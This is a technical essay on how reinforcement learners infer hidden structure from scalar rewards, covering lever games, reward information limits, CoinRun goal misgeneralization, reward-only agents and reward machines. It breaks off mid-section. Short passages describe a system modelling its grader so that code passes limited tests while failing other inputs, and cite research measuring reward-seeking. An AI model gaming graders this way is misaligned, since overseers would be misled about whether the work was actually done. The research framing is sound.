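# How systems trained only on scalar rewards learn the structure behind them

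## What a scalar reward can teach and how to tell what was learned

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. The reward is a scalar, meaning a single number, such as points in a game, a pass or fail from a test suite, or a mark out of ten from a human judge. The system receives it for an action, an answer or a whole episode (one complete run of a task), without an explanation. Researchers have trained game-playing programs, robots and large language models this way.

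A system trained only on scalar rewards may learn little more than which actions have led to reward. It may also learn the latent structure behind the rewards, meaning the unobserved facts that produce them, such as a rule, a condition of the environment, or the preferences of whoever gives the score. A record of which actions led to reward becomes outdated when circumstances change, while a system that has modelled the latent structure correctly can adapt quickly.

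### The basic vocabulary

At each step, the environment is in some state, the learner, or agent, picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and moves to a new state. In a maze, the state is the agent's position, the actions are the four directions, and the reward might be 10 for reaching the exit and 0 otherwise. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In modern systems, the policy is usually a neural network that takes in the state and outputs a probability for each action.

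The agent's aim is a high total over time, and later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1 sets how much less:

total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, an exit worth 10 counts for 10 if it is one move away, 9 if it is two and 8.1 if it is three. The value of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total it can expect if it takes that action first. An agent with correct Q-values for the best policy can act well just by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

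Those Q-values obey a consistency condition called the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the state that follows, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. An action's value is the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards. The agent can use this equation to learn. After each step, it moves its old estimate of Q(s, a) a fraction of the way towards the sum of the reward it just received and its discounted estimate for the next state. In the maze, the squares beside the exit acquire high values first, and the values then spread backwards one square at a time.

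This procedure, Q-learning, is the textbook example of model-free learning because it doesn't predict which state comes next. A model-based learner estimates the next state and reward for each action, so it can work out the consequences of a plan it has never tried. The two labels describe an algorithm's design rather than what a large network contains after training, so a network trained by a model-free method may still learn something that works like a model.

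All of this assumes that the agent can see the state, but often it can't. A card player, for example, doesn't see the other hands. A hidden state is a fact about the present situation that affects reward but is not observed by the agent. The agent has to use its history instead, because earlier rewards and observations contain information about the hidden state.

### Two levers

Psychologists and neuroscientists have long given people and animals versions of a game called probabilistic reversal learning. In this version, an agent chooses between two levers, A and B. One gives a reward on 80% of pulls and the other on 20%, and these probabilities occasionally swap without notice. The agent sees only whether its own pull was rewarded.

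Suppose A has been the good lever for some time and then begins to fail. An averaging learner keeps one estimate per lever and moves it a tenth of the way to each result:

Q(A) ← Q(A) + 0.1 · (r − Q(A))

where r is 1 for a win and 0 for a failure. Its estimates start at 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, and every failure multiplies the estimate for A by 0.9. After 13 failures in a row the estimate is 0.203, still above B's. After 14 it is 0.183, and the learner finally prefers B.

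An inferring learner starts with more information. It is given exactly two possible states, "A is good" and "B is good", and assigns the first a probability of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. A failure at A has a probability of 0.2 if A is good and 0.8 if B is good. By Bayes' rule, each failure at A therefore divides the odds by four, from 19 to 4.75, then 1.19, then 0.30. After three failures, B is more likely to be the good option.

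| Failures in a row at A | Averaging learner's estimates (A, B) | Inferring learner's probability that A is good | Inferring learner's expected pay (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80, 0.20 | 95% | 0.77, 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.72, 0.20 | 83% | 0.70, 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.65, 0.20 | 54% | 0.53, 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.58, 0.20 | 23% | 0.34, 0.66 |

The calculation ignores the chance that the levers swap during the run. A fuller version allows for a swap by shifting a little probability to the other state after every trial. *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* does this with the same 0.8 and 0.2.

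If anything, runs of pure failure make the averaging learner look better than it would after a real swap. Lever A then still gives a reward a fifth of the time, so the learner's estimate for A drifts towards 0.2 and falls below its estimate for B only after an unlucky run of failures. For the inferring learner, a win exactly cancels a failure, and it changes levers once failures outnumber wins by three. After a swap, this takes five pulls on average.

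In the last column of the table, the inferring learner's expected pay for B has risen from 0.23 to 0.66, although nobody has pulled B. The averaging learner updates only its estimate for the lever it pulled. The inferring learner computes both estimates from the probability p that A is good: A should pay 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), and B should pay 0.2p + 0.8(1 − p). A failure at A lowers p, which raises the estimate for B. This requires knowing that the levers' pay rates mirror each other, which is separate from suspecting that something has changed. *Interaction and functional specialization across a distributed neural circuit*, a study of macaques, distinguishes the two: an animal that has inferred a switch might still have to try the other option to learn its worth, or it might infer that worth directly.

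Quick switching alone does not prove that a learner is reasoning about hidden states. *Striatal dysfunction during reversal learning in unmedicated schizophrenia patients* modelled patients' choices with ordinary averaging and with a "double update" rule that revises both options on every trial. If the averaging learner is given a similar rule, so that each result at A also moves B's estimate a tenth of the way towards the opposite result, it changes levers after five failures instead of 14. It switches faster because its designer built the opposite relation between the levers into the update rule, and it still does not represent probabilities or states.

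The inferring learner's advantage also came from information it was given in advance, namely the two states, their reward rates and the fact that they swap. A system trained from scratch has to learn all of that, and rewards provide little information.

### How much information a reward carries

A yes-or-no reward carries at most one bit, the information in the toss of a fair coin. If success has probability p, the most a learner can gain from one result is, on average, the entropy

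H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which peaks at one bit when p is 50% and falls away on both sides. At a 1% chance of success it is about 0.08 bits, because the result is nearly always the failure that the learner expected. At 0% or 100% it is nothing.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this curve in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*. When a language model failed most attempts at a programming task, they restarted it partway through one of its successful attempts. When it passed most attempts, they restarted it partway through a failed one. Both changes moved the pass rate towards 50%. With this method, a 14-billion-parameter model matched the ordinary method's best score in about half the time.

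Suppose that one of 1,024 equally likely rules is true. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, identifying the rule takes ten bits and so at least ten yes-or-no rewards. Ten are enough only if every trial splits the remaining rules in half. If each trial succeeds 1% of the time, the minimum rises to about 124 trials. A learner that can test only one rule per trial will need around 512 trials on average.

Noise further reduces what a reward can teach. When the player of the two-lever game has no idea which lever is good, a pull is equally likely to win or lose, so its result contains one bit of information. Of that bit, 0.72 bits come from the lever's randomness and only 0.28 bits are about the hidden state.

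A finer score can carry more information, up to log₂ B bits if it has B distinguishable levels. But Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *STRIDE* that two chains of reasoning with quite different mistakes can still receive the same score, so the score doesn't indicate where the mistake is.

The limit can be stated precisely for policy-gradient methods, which developers mostly use on language models. The model samples an answer, and training makes that answer more or less likely according to how its reward compares with the average. The model's own answer fixes the direction of the change, and the reward affects only a single number, which gives the change's size and sign. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 essay from an AI company on fine-tuning large networks by training small add-ons, derives from this that an update cannot contain more information about the unknown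 reward function than the entropy of that number. By its count, the 5.3 million episodes that trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, supplied about 5.3 million bits, fewer than the number of adjustable parameters in even a small add-on to a large network.

The same essay notes that an algorithm could extract far more from each episode if it also learned to predict its observations. The bound covers only information that arrives through the reward, and most agents also receive a lot of other information, such as the walls an agent sees in a maze. Any claim that a system learned some structure "from reward alone" therefore depends on what else its designers let it see.

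### Why a strong prior changes what the bits can do

Ten bits can pick one item out of 1,024, and the quality of the result depends on what the items are. A learner choosing among 1,024 competent ways of tackling a mathematics problem ends up with a competent method, while one choosing among arbitrary tables of moves ends up with only a table. The inferring learner at the levers also started with a useful set of options. It had only two states to tell apart, so it learned a lot from three pulls.

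Language models learn to predict large amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins, so they start it with a rich set of alternatives. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) showed how little then needs to change. They froze a model with about seven billion parameters and trained only 13 numbers, 26 bytes in all. With right-or-wrong rewards, its accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions raised it to only 83%. They attribute this gap to the many bits of information in a worked solution, most of which are irrelevant to getting the answer right and which the model has no way to separate from the relevant ones. With rewards, the features that matter correlate with the score, and the others average out over repeated samples.

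Twenty-six bytes are too few to hold school arithmetic, so the model must already have had the skill. Morris and colleagues mention that the pretraining data for this family of models may have included similar problems. That would weaken the result as evidence about learning to reason, but it fits the point about priors well.

A large rise in score is poor evidence that the reward supplied much information. In a related case, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that picking one of eight finished training runs by its score adds at most three bits of information, however far apart the scores are.

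*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, concludes that rewards can produce changes that lie a few bits away from the starting model but cannot teach something like language from nothing. It argues that earlier game-playing agents needed enormous amounts of experience because rewards had to supply everything they knew. I trust the conclusion more than the essay's details because the extreme case follows from the entropy formula. A model that never succeeds at a task gets the same reward every time and learns nothing from it.

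### When several rules fit the same rewards

More rewards help only if the candidate rules predict different rewards. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) give the standard example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for touching the coin. The game generates a new level each time, but in training the coin was always at the far right, against a wall. The agents became good at the game. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

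On every training level, "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" earn the same reward. In the lever example, each failure divided the odds between two hypotheses by four, but here each level leaves the odds unchanged, so more training levels like these would not help. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, meaning that the data fit several explanations equally well. Which one the agent learns then depends on its prior biases, and moving right was apparently easier to learn than recognising a coin.

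Success rates can hide what an agent has learned. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent picked up the moved coin in 59% of levels, but a script that chose at random among three rightward moves did so in 55.5%, because the coin is often in the way.

Varying the training levels helps. Langosco and colleagues found a great improvement when just 2% of the levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level were enough to train an agent that could find them anywhere. But the remedy is less dependable than these results suggest. In a maze game with cheese instead of a coin, Langosco and colleagues found that agents kept heading for the usual corner until the cheese had appeared over quite a large region.

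The agent's behavior fit "go to the wall" as well as "get to the right-hand end". To tell which it had learned, the researchers built a wall that the character could walk through. The agent reached this wall in 114 cases and kept going right in all of them. But the critic, the part of the same system that estimates value, had learned a different wrong rule from the same rewards. It gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference.

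### What a learner may model, and how to check

The coin agent had learned enough about its world to jump gaps and dodge enemies on levels it had never seen. It was wrong only about what earned the reward. Asking whether a system "has a model" therefore requires specifying what the model is of, and there are at least three possibilities.

The structure behind a scalar reward has three parts. The first is the environment, which determines what follows from each action, including changes to hidden states. The second is the reward rule, which determines which outcomes earn reward. Some researchers write such rules as reward machines, small automata that record the part of the history on which reward depends. The third is the grader, which assigns the score and can be a person, a program or a language model.

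In CoinRun the rule and the grader match, since the game's code gives a reward exactly when the character touches the coin. They differ when grading is fallible. For example, a programming task may require a program that works on every input, while the grader runs only twenty tests. A system that has modelled the rule writes a working program. One that has modelled the grader may get the same score with a program that passes the twenty tests but fails on other inputs.

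The easiest check is to observe behaviour in new situations. Researchers set up a case where two models the system might have learned predict different actions, as with the moved coin and the permeable wall, and see which action it takes. This requires no access to the system's internals, but good behaviour can arise without any model. *What Does It Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the example of a program that predicts tic-tac-toe positions perfectly by looking up the moves in a table, though few people would say the table contains a model of the game.

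A linear probe tests whether a network's internal activity contains a particular fact, such as which lever is currently good. Researchers run the network through many situations, record its activity, and train a simple classifier, essentially a weighted sum, to predict the fact from that activity. The classifier has to be simple because a more complex one might compute the fact itself. If the classifier succeeds on situations it was not trained on, the network's activity contains the fact in a readable form.

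That is still weaker evidence than it sounds, and Li and colleagues add two safeguards. The first is to train the same kind of probe on the raw input, to check whether the fact could already be read from it. This can easily happen with the levers. Leaving swaps aside, the logarithm of the odds that A is good is a running sum that rises by a fixed amount for every win at A or failure at B and falls by the same amount otherwise. A linear probe given the full list of pulls and results could therefore identify the good lever without any network. The second safeguard is to make sure that the fact is not just the output the task demands, since a network trained to report sentiment would be expected to represent sentiment.

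A probe may also find a fact that the network never uses. Researchers can test for this with an intervention, in which they change something inside the network and see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. Li and colleagues cite a network that learned to write product reviews one character at a time, in which a single neuron tracked the reviewer's sentiment. Holding that neuron at zero made the network write negative reviews, and holding it at one made it write positive ones. In the lever example, researchers could alter the activity that the probe reads as "A is good" until the probe reads it as "B is good", then see whether the agent pulls B. Results are often partial, since a network can use a model for some of its choices and rules of thumb for the rest.

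Researchers can also change what a language model believes about its grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this to measure reward-seeking, the tendency to choose behaviour based on what the model believes the grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that favoured a certain style of code and another authority, such as the user or the developer, that favoured the opposite. The other set reversed these preferences. The difference between the copies' behaviour shows whose preference the model follows. The documents included an opposing authority because a model that has learned only that the grader likes a style might adopt it on the assumption that the user likes it too.

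## An agent that sees nothing but its own rewards

In *Reward as Observation*, Byrd, Blevins and colleagues (2026) trained agents whose only input was their past rewards and actions. The agents moved a point to a target, balanced a pole on a cart and drove a racing car.

The agent was given only rewards so that its policy would not depend on a particular kind of picture. A policy trained on overhead pictures of a racetrack usually fails when the pictures change to a driver's view, even though the track, steering and scoring stay the same. A policy that never receives pictures avoids this problem, but it has to navigate using only its rewards, a series of single numbers.

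### The network and its memory

An agent sometimes needs only its last action and the reward that followed. *Adaptive Exploration for Latent-State Bandits* (2026) uses these two as a stand-in for the hidden state in lever games where that state changes slowly. A driving policy needs a longer history because the car changes position at every step and many positions give the same reward.

Byrd and colleagues stored that history in an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of recurrent neural network. A recurrent network carries a list of numbers, its memory, from one step to the next. At each step, this one combines its memory with the latest action and reward, and the policy uses the result to choose the next action. Training shapes what the network keeps and discards.

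The agent therefore learns at two speeds. Over many episodes, PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, adjusts the network's weights. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the memory changes during an episode. General facts about the task, such as how far one step moves the agent, therefore have to be in the weights, while any estimate of the agent's current position has to be in the memory.

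*Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) had already used this arrangement for lever games. Its LSTM received only its last reward, its last action and the trial number. One game had eleven levers and lasted five pulls. Nine levers gave a reward of 1, and one gave 5, but the position of this best lever changed each episode. The eleventh lever gave a reward between 0.1 and 1, which, multiplied by ten, was the number of the best lever. The trained agent pulled the eleventh lever once and then went straight to the best one. In simpler games with two levers, performance fell to chance when the researchers removed the reward from the network's input.

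### Locating oneself from rewards

Suppose an agent is at (3, 4) but doesn't know it, and its goal is at the origin. The agent can compute its distance to the goal from the reward. That distance is 5, but every point on the circle of radius 5 around the goal gives the same reward.

The agent takes one step in the x direction, and the squared distance rises to 32. From any starting point (x, y), such a step changes the squared distance by

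(x + 1)² + y² − (x² + y²) = 2x + 1

Here the change is 7, so x = 3. Since x² + y² = 25, y is either 4 or −4. One step in the y direction then raises the squared distance from 32 to 41. This change of 9 equals 2y + 1, so y = 4. The agent started at (3, 4), is now at (4, 5), and can head straight for the goal.

Like the inferring learner's calculation at the two levers, this one requires a lot of prior knowledge. The agent must know how the reward depends on distance, so that it can convert rewards into distances. It must also know the length and direction of its steps, and that the goal has not moved. The distance readings have to be accurate too. If the second is 1% too high, x comes out as 3.3. A new LSTM has none of this knowledge and must acquire it in training.

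The choice of steps matters too. If the agent had taken its second step in the x direction as well, it would still not know whether y was 4 or −4. *Observability-Aware Control for Quadrotor Formation Flight with Range-only Measurement* (Go, Chong and colleagues, 2024) studies the same problem in a drone that measures only its distance from a leader and so cannot fix its relative position from one reading. The drone's controller chooses manoeuvres that make later readings more informative, which improved its position estimates in simulations and test flights.

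In D dimensions, the method needs D + 1 readings, one at the start and one after a step along each axis. The agent takes these steps before it knows which way to go, so they can lead it away from the goal, as both did in the example.

### Takens' theorem

Byrd and colleagues argue that their method is feasible because of a theorem that Floris Takens published in 1981. The theorem concerns a system whose state has D dimensions and changes according to a fixed, smooth law. An observer records one number that depends smoothly on the state. Takens proved that, for typical laws and typical measurements, 2D + 1 readings at equal intervals are enough to distinguish every state from every other.

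For example, an observer might record only the height of a mark on the rim of a wheel that turns at constant speed. The mark's angle is the whole state, so D is 1. A single height fits two angles, one where the mark is rising and one where it is falling. A second reading a moment later distinguishes them.

Two readings are enough for the wheel, but three are needed for a general guarantee. If the observer plots each pair of readings as a point on paper, the points trace a curve as the state varies. Such curves often cross themselves, and at a crossing two different states give the same pair of readings. With three readings, the curve lies in three-dimensional space, where a crossing is a coincidence that a tiny change to the curve would remove. Similarly, a D-dimensional surface typically doesn't intersect itself in 2D + 1 dimensions.

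The theorem establishes that the readings determine the state, but it doesn't give the formula for converting readings into the state. Topel and Ferguson (2026), in *Data-driven reconstruction of dynamical systems using Takens' Theorem*, train neural networks to approximate that formula. A network also can't recover the original coordinates without some direct observations of the state. As *State-Space Reconstruction* (2007) explains, the readings fix the state only up to a smooth change of coordinates, so a network's version of a map might be stretched and bent.

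Robinson (2005) warns in *A topological delay embedding theorem for infinite-dimensional dynamical systems* that the theorem's assumptions are strong and hard to verify in practice. Noise is another difficulty. According to *Stochastic embeddings of dynamical phenomena through variational autoencoders* (2020), small fluctuations in the readings can have large effects on the reconstruction.

Takens' theorem fits a reward-only agent only loosely in other ways. It covers systems that run by themselves, whereas an agent's actions keep changing the state. *Memory in Behavioral Models as Motion on a Slow Invariant Manifold* (2026), which deals with electronic circuits, uses a later theorem by Stark because Takens' theorem does not cover driven systems. Topel and Ferguson add that a measurement with a symmetry cannot tell symmetric states apart. Distance from a goal is such a measurement, because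 it stays the same when the agent moves in a circle around the goal.

In the point-moving task, the agent's state never changes if it stands still, so a thousand readings contain no more information than the first. It can learn more only by taking steps whose direction it knows, and these steps also break the circular symmetry. The worked example therefore explains better than Takens' theorem how the agent can solve the task.

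### How well the agents did

In the point-mass task, each action shifts a point on a plane, and the reward falls exponentially with its distance from the target. In cart-pole, the agent keeps a pole upright on a moving cart. Its reward depends mainly on the cosine of the pole's angle, with adjustments for effort, speed and position. In car racing, the reward is

r = exp(−d) · cos θ

where d is the distance to the next waypoint and θ is the angle between the car's heading and the track. A car pointing 20 degrees too far left gets the same reward as one pointing 20 degrees too far right. Byrd and colleagues observed that their car occasionally left the centre line before correcting its course, which they interpret as a way of gaining information from the reward.

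In point mass, the reward-only agents reached 95% of the performance of agents that saw the state. They reached 66% in cart-pole and 70% in car racing. The cart-pole figure is uncertain because in another comparison in the same paper, the reward-only agent scored 836 and the state-based agent 915, or 91%, and Byrd and colleagues do not explain the difference.

They also varied the number of dimensions in the point-mass task while keeping the length of the history fixed. The scores below are percentages of the maximum reward.

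| Dimensions (D) | Readings needed under Takens' condition (2D + 1) | Agent that sees only rewards | Agent that sees the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| 2 | 5 | 97.1 | 99.6 |
| 3 | 7 | 95.9 | 99.5 |
| 4 | 9 | 88.1 | 99.3 |
| 5 | 11 | 86.0 | 99.1 |
| 6 | 13 | 57.2 | 99.1 |

The reward-only agent's shortfall from the maximum grew from 1.3 points to 42.8, roughly doubling on average with each added dimension. Byrd and colleagues had expected the error to grow exponentially. They argue that as dimensions are added, an agent becomes exponentially less likely to take steps in sufficiently different directions. The worked example gives some reason to doubt this conjecture, since an agent that deliberately moves along each axis in turn needs only one extra step per dimension. A simpler explanation for at least part of the growing shortfall is the fixed length of the agent's history,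 because a history long enough for one dimension may be too short for six.

They also derive a limit on how much an error in the estimated state can cost. If the estimate is never off by more than ε, and the value of a state changes by at most L per unit of distance, the loss in value is at most

Lε / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. With L = 2, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, that is a loss of at most 2. The limit is less useful at the start of an episode, when the agent has had only one reading and ε may be as large as the whole arena.

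### Transfer to new surroundings

Byrd and colleagues then moved the car-racing policy, without retraining, from the flat overhead game to a three-dimensional version. Its driving there was indistinguishable from the expert's in the original game. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the track and physics were the same, so the same actions produced the same rewards and the policy's inputs did not change.

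In a second, more demanding transfer, the same policy steered a simulated Stretch, a wheeled household robot, along corridors in digital scans of two real buildings, and it succeeded in both. The simulator calculated the reward from the robot's position relative to a recorded route, so something outside the policy still had to track where the robot was.

A policy of this kind can also work from an estimated reward. The researchers used 100,000 camera images of cart-pole to train one network to estimate the state and another to estimate the reward. Using these estimates, the state-based policy scored 189, about the same as random actions, while the reward-based policy scored 736. The reward, a single number, was much easier to estimate from the images than the five numbers that describe the state.

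### Dense rewards and an expert teacher

All of these tasks have dense rewards, which vary across most of the states an agent visits. A sparse reward arrives only on rare events, such as reaching the goal. If the agent at (3, 4) received 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, its three readings would all be 0, and it would learn only that the goal is not at any of those three places. The original car-racing game has a sparse reward, which Byrd and colleagues replaced with the formula above.

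Their dense rewards work much like measuring instruments, because an accurate reading of exp(−d) gives the distance d exactly, far more than the one bit a yes-or-no reward can carry. The designers could write such a formula because they already knew which facts about the state mattered. The results therefore don't show that an agent could find its way with the kind of reward most tasks naturally provide.

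Nor was the reward the only thing the agents learned from. During training, Byrd and colleagues also used an expert policy that saw the full state. At each step they penalised the reward-only policy by the squared difference between its action and the expert's:

loss = PPO loss + (a − a*)²

where a is the policy's action and a* the expert's. Unlike a reward, this gives the policy a specific action to copy. After training the expert is gone, but what it taught remains in the weights.

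When the researchers left the expert out, performance fell only slightly in point mass and cart-pole, so rewards were nearly enough for learning those two tasks as well as for performing them. Performance fell much more in car racing. The episode ends when the car leaves the track, so an untrained agent without an expert gets few rewards to learn from. Wang and colleagues needed no expert for their lever games, where a bad choice wastes one pull and the next pull still brings a reward.

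### Looking for a position inside the network

The agents' success doesn't establish that their memories contained a position. Byrd and colleagues describe a simpler way to drive that needs no map, in which the agent continues while the reward stays high and corrects its steering when the reward drops.

Even a direct path to the goal is weak evidence that an agent has inferred its position relative to the goal. In the worked example, the steps in x and y raised the squared distance by 7 and 9. An agent that reversed direction in those proportions would move 7 units left for every 9 down, which is almost the same as the true direction from (4, 5) to the goal, 4 left for every 5 down. To tell the two strategies apart, researchers could cut off the reward after the first few steps. An agent with a stored position could still reach the goal by keeping track of its own movements, while one that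 follows changes in the reward would have nothing to guide it. Byrd and colleagues report neither this test nor a probe of the LSTM's memory, so their evidence that the agent infers its position is only behavioural.

There is good evidence that recurrent networks can hold such a reconstruction. *Linear Recurrent Neural Networks as Time-Delay Embeddings* (2026) derives conditions under which simple ones preserve the information in Takens' delayed readings. According to *Applications of Machine Learning to Modelling and Analysing Dynamical Systems* (2023), Uribarri and Mindlin found that suitable LSTMs appear to learn a reconstruction in their memory. Ostrow, Eisen and Fiete (2024), in *Delay Embedding Theory of Neural Sequence Models*, found usable reconstructions in two other types of network. But they had trained those networks to predict the next reading, which directly favors modelling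 the system.

*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) reports the kind of test that is missing here, for networks trained on rewards. The agents moved through simulated houses without vision, but they received their own position and the goal's. A linear probe of the LSTM's memory identified collisions with 98% accuracy, although the agents had no collision sensor. The researchers also decoded maps of the free space from the memory. When they transplanted one agent's memory into another, the second agent found much better routes through the same house and took shortcuts. Such probing is now common enough that *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) uses it to measure what a drone's navigation policy loses when a pilot briefly takes over.

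Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, came closest to Byrd and colleagues' conditions. They trained LSTMs on two-lever games with only actions and rewards as input, then compared each LSTM's memory with the record an ideal player would keep. For win-or-lose levers, that record is a count of each lever's wins and losses. A small network could translate one into the other with little error. However, the memories of untrained LSTMs often matched the ideal record about as closely, probably because even a random recurrent network retains traces of its inputs.

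Researchers probing the point-mass agent would therefore need an untrained LSTM for comparison. If x and y were much easier to read from the trained LSTM's memory than from the untrained one's, they could take a trained agent at (4, 5), change its stored y from 5 to −5, and see whether it moved up instead of down.

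## Reward machines: writing down a rule that explains past rewards

Researchers have to probe an LSTM's memory to find out what it has stored about past rewards. A reward machine stores the same kind of information in a form people can read. It has a few states and rules for moving between them, and each state stands for a part of the history that affects later rewards.

The standard example is a delivery task in a simulated office, a grid of 12 by 9 squares. The agent sees its position and moves one square at a time. It gets a reward of 1 for bringing coffee from the coffee machine to the office and 0 for everything else. The reward for reaching the office therefore depends on whether the agent has already been to the coffee machine, even when its position and last move are the same.

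Rewards like this are history-dependent, or non-Markovian. A Markovian reward depends only on the latest step (the state, the action and the next state), and ordinary Q-learning relies on this. Suppose an agent knows only its position and has coffee on half of its arrivals at the office. Its Q-value for the last step stays near 0.5, which is wrong both with coffee and without it. The agent also can't follow the right plan, because the best direction on a square between the coffee machine and the office depends on whether it already has coffee, and its Q-values there are the same either way.

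Whether the agent has coffee is a hidden state, but it is easier to infer than the good lever in the reversal game, where the history gave only a probability. An agent that keeps track of the right part of its history can tell for certain whether it has coffee.

### The parts of a reward machine

A reward machine has a set of states, one of which is the starting state, and a vocabulary of events. Two functions specify what happens when the machine is in state u and the events e occur:

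δ(u, e) = the next machine state

σ(u, e) = the reward

A separate labelling function translates each step in the environment into events. In the office, it outputs "coffee" when the agent enters the coffee machine's square. The reward machine for the delivery task needs two states, and the episode ends on delivery.

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | Coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
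| No coffee | Office, or nothing | No coffee | 0 |
| Has coffee | Coffee, or nothing | Has coffee | 0 |
| Has coffee | Office | End | 1 |

The agent runs this machine alongside the environment and chooses actions based on both its position and the machine's state. Together, these make the reward Markovian again, so standard algorithms work. For example, the agent can keep a separate table of Q-values for each machine state.

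When Rodrigo Toro Icarte and three co-authors introduced reward machines in 2018, people wrote them by hand. Researchers have since tried to infer them from experience.

### Two traces that rule out a one-state machine

A trace records the events and rewards in an episode. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses a map with the coffee machine at (3, 6) and the office at (4, 4). From (4, 6), an agent can step left to the coffee machine, step back and then go down twice to the office, or it can skip the coffee and go straight down.

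| Trace | Events | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A | coffee, nothing, nothing, office | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| B | nothing, office | 0, 0 |

If trace A comes first, a one-state machine can explain it by assigning a reward of 1 to the office and 0 to everything else. Trace B rules this out, because the machine predicts a reward of 1 for the last step, where the agent receives 0. No other one-state machine can fit both traces, because with a single state the reward depends only on the event, and "office" would need a reward of both 1 and 0.

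The two-state machine in the earlier table fits both traces, but so does a machine that changes state on every uneventful move and gives a reward at the office only after an even number of them. Trace A has two uneventful moves and trace B has one, so this second machine also gets every reward right. A third trace can distinguish the two machines. If an agent without coffee walks into a wall, which leaves it where it was, and then goes down twice, it makes two uneventful moves before reaching the office. The second machine predicts a reward of 1, but the agent receives 0.

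This is a small version of the identifiability problem from CoinRun, but here the agent can produce a trace that separates the two rules. It may do so if it keeps acting on its hypothesis and checking the rewards.

### Learning the machine and the policy together

Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, turned this process into an algorithm. The agent receives the events and the rewards but not the machine. It starts with some initial hypothesis and repeats four steps:

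1. It plays an episode, choosing actions by the Q-values for the current state of its hypothesised machine, with some random actions for exploration.
2. It runs the episode's events through the machine and compares the predicted rewards with the ones it received.
3. If they all match, it keeps the machine and plays another episode.
4. If any reward differs, it adds the trace to its collection of counterexamples, finds a smallest machine that reproduces every trace in the collection, and resets its Q-values.

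After each move in an episode, the agent updates the Q-values for every machine state, not only the current one. Suppose the agent has the correct machine and enters the office without coffee. The machine implies that the same move would have earned a reward of 1 with coffee, so the agent also updates its "has coffee" table, using a reward it never received. The inferring learner at the levers similarly raised its estimate for lever B without pulling it. If the machine is wrong, these extra updates are wrong too.

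The algorithm looks for a smallest machine because a large enough one can fit any set of consistent traces by giving every point in every trace its own state. Such a machine would predict nothing about a new trace. A smaller machine generalises because it has to treat different histories alike.

Finding the smallest machine is computationally hard (NP-complete). One method uses a logic solver to check whether any one-state machine fits, then any two-state machine, and so on. In their experiments, Xu and colleagues used a faster method that starts with a state for every point in the traces and merges states as long as the result still reproduces the rewards. They also inferred new machines only at intervals and carried over Q-values between equivalent states.

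With the exact search, they proved that the algorithm converges with probability 1 to an optimal policy, and to a machine that gives the right rewards for every sequence of events that can occur. The proof requires episodes of at least

2^(m + 1) · (n + 1) − 1

steps, where m is the number of environment states and n is the number of states in the true machine. For the office grid, with 108 squares, that is more than 10³³ steps. The experiments used episodes of at most 1,000 steps and the faster method, which the proof does not cover, so the practical case for the algorithm rests on its results.

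One test was a driving task that gave a reward of 1 for reaching a destination without breaking the right-of-way rules. The car had to stop for exactly one time unit at each intersection on an ordinary road and never stop at intersections on a priority road. The two comparison methods were Q-learning, which was given a record of the events so far, and a hierarchical method that learns subtasks separately.

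| Test | With an inferred reward machine | Comparison methods |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Optimal within 100,000 steps | Near zero for up to 2 million steps |
| Office, four tasks | Optimal within 150,000 steps | 60% of the optimum within 200,000 steps |
| Minecraft-style crafting, four tasks | Optimal within 400,000 steps | 50% of the optimum within 600,000 steps |

The record of past events was a weak memory for the driving task because it could show that the car had stopped somewhere, but not that it had stopped exactly once at the current intersection. In one typical driving run, the final machine had a different structure from the true one but gave the same rewards for every sequence of events the car could produce, so more driving could not have distinguished them.

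### When the reward rule is simple and the world is not

In the office example, the agent sees its position, and the hard part is the reward rule. *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, by Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, studies cases where the hard part is the environment. In one, pressing a button in a yellow room makes a cookie appear in either a red or a blue room. The agent gets a reward of 1 for eating the cookie, and it sees only the room it is in.

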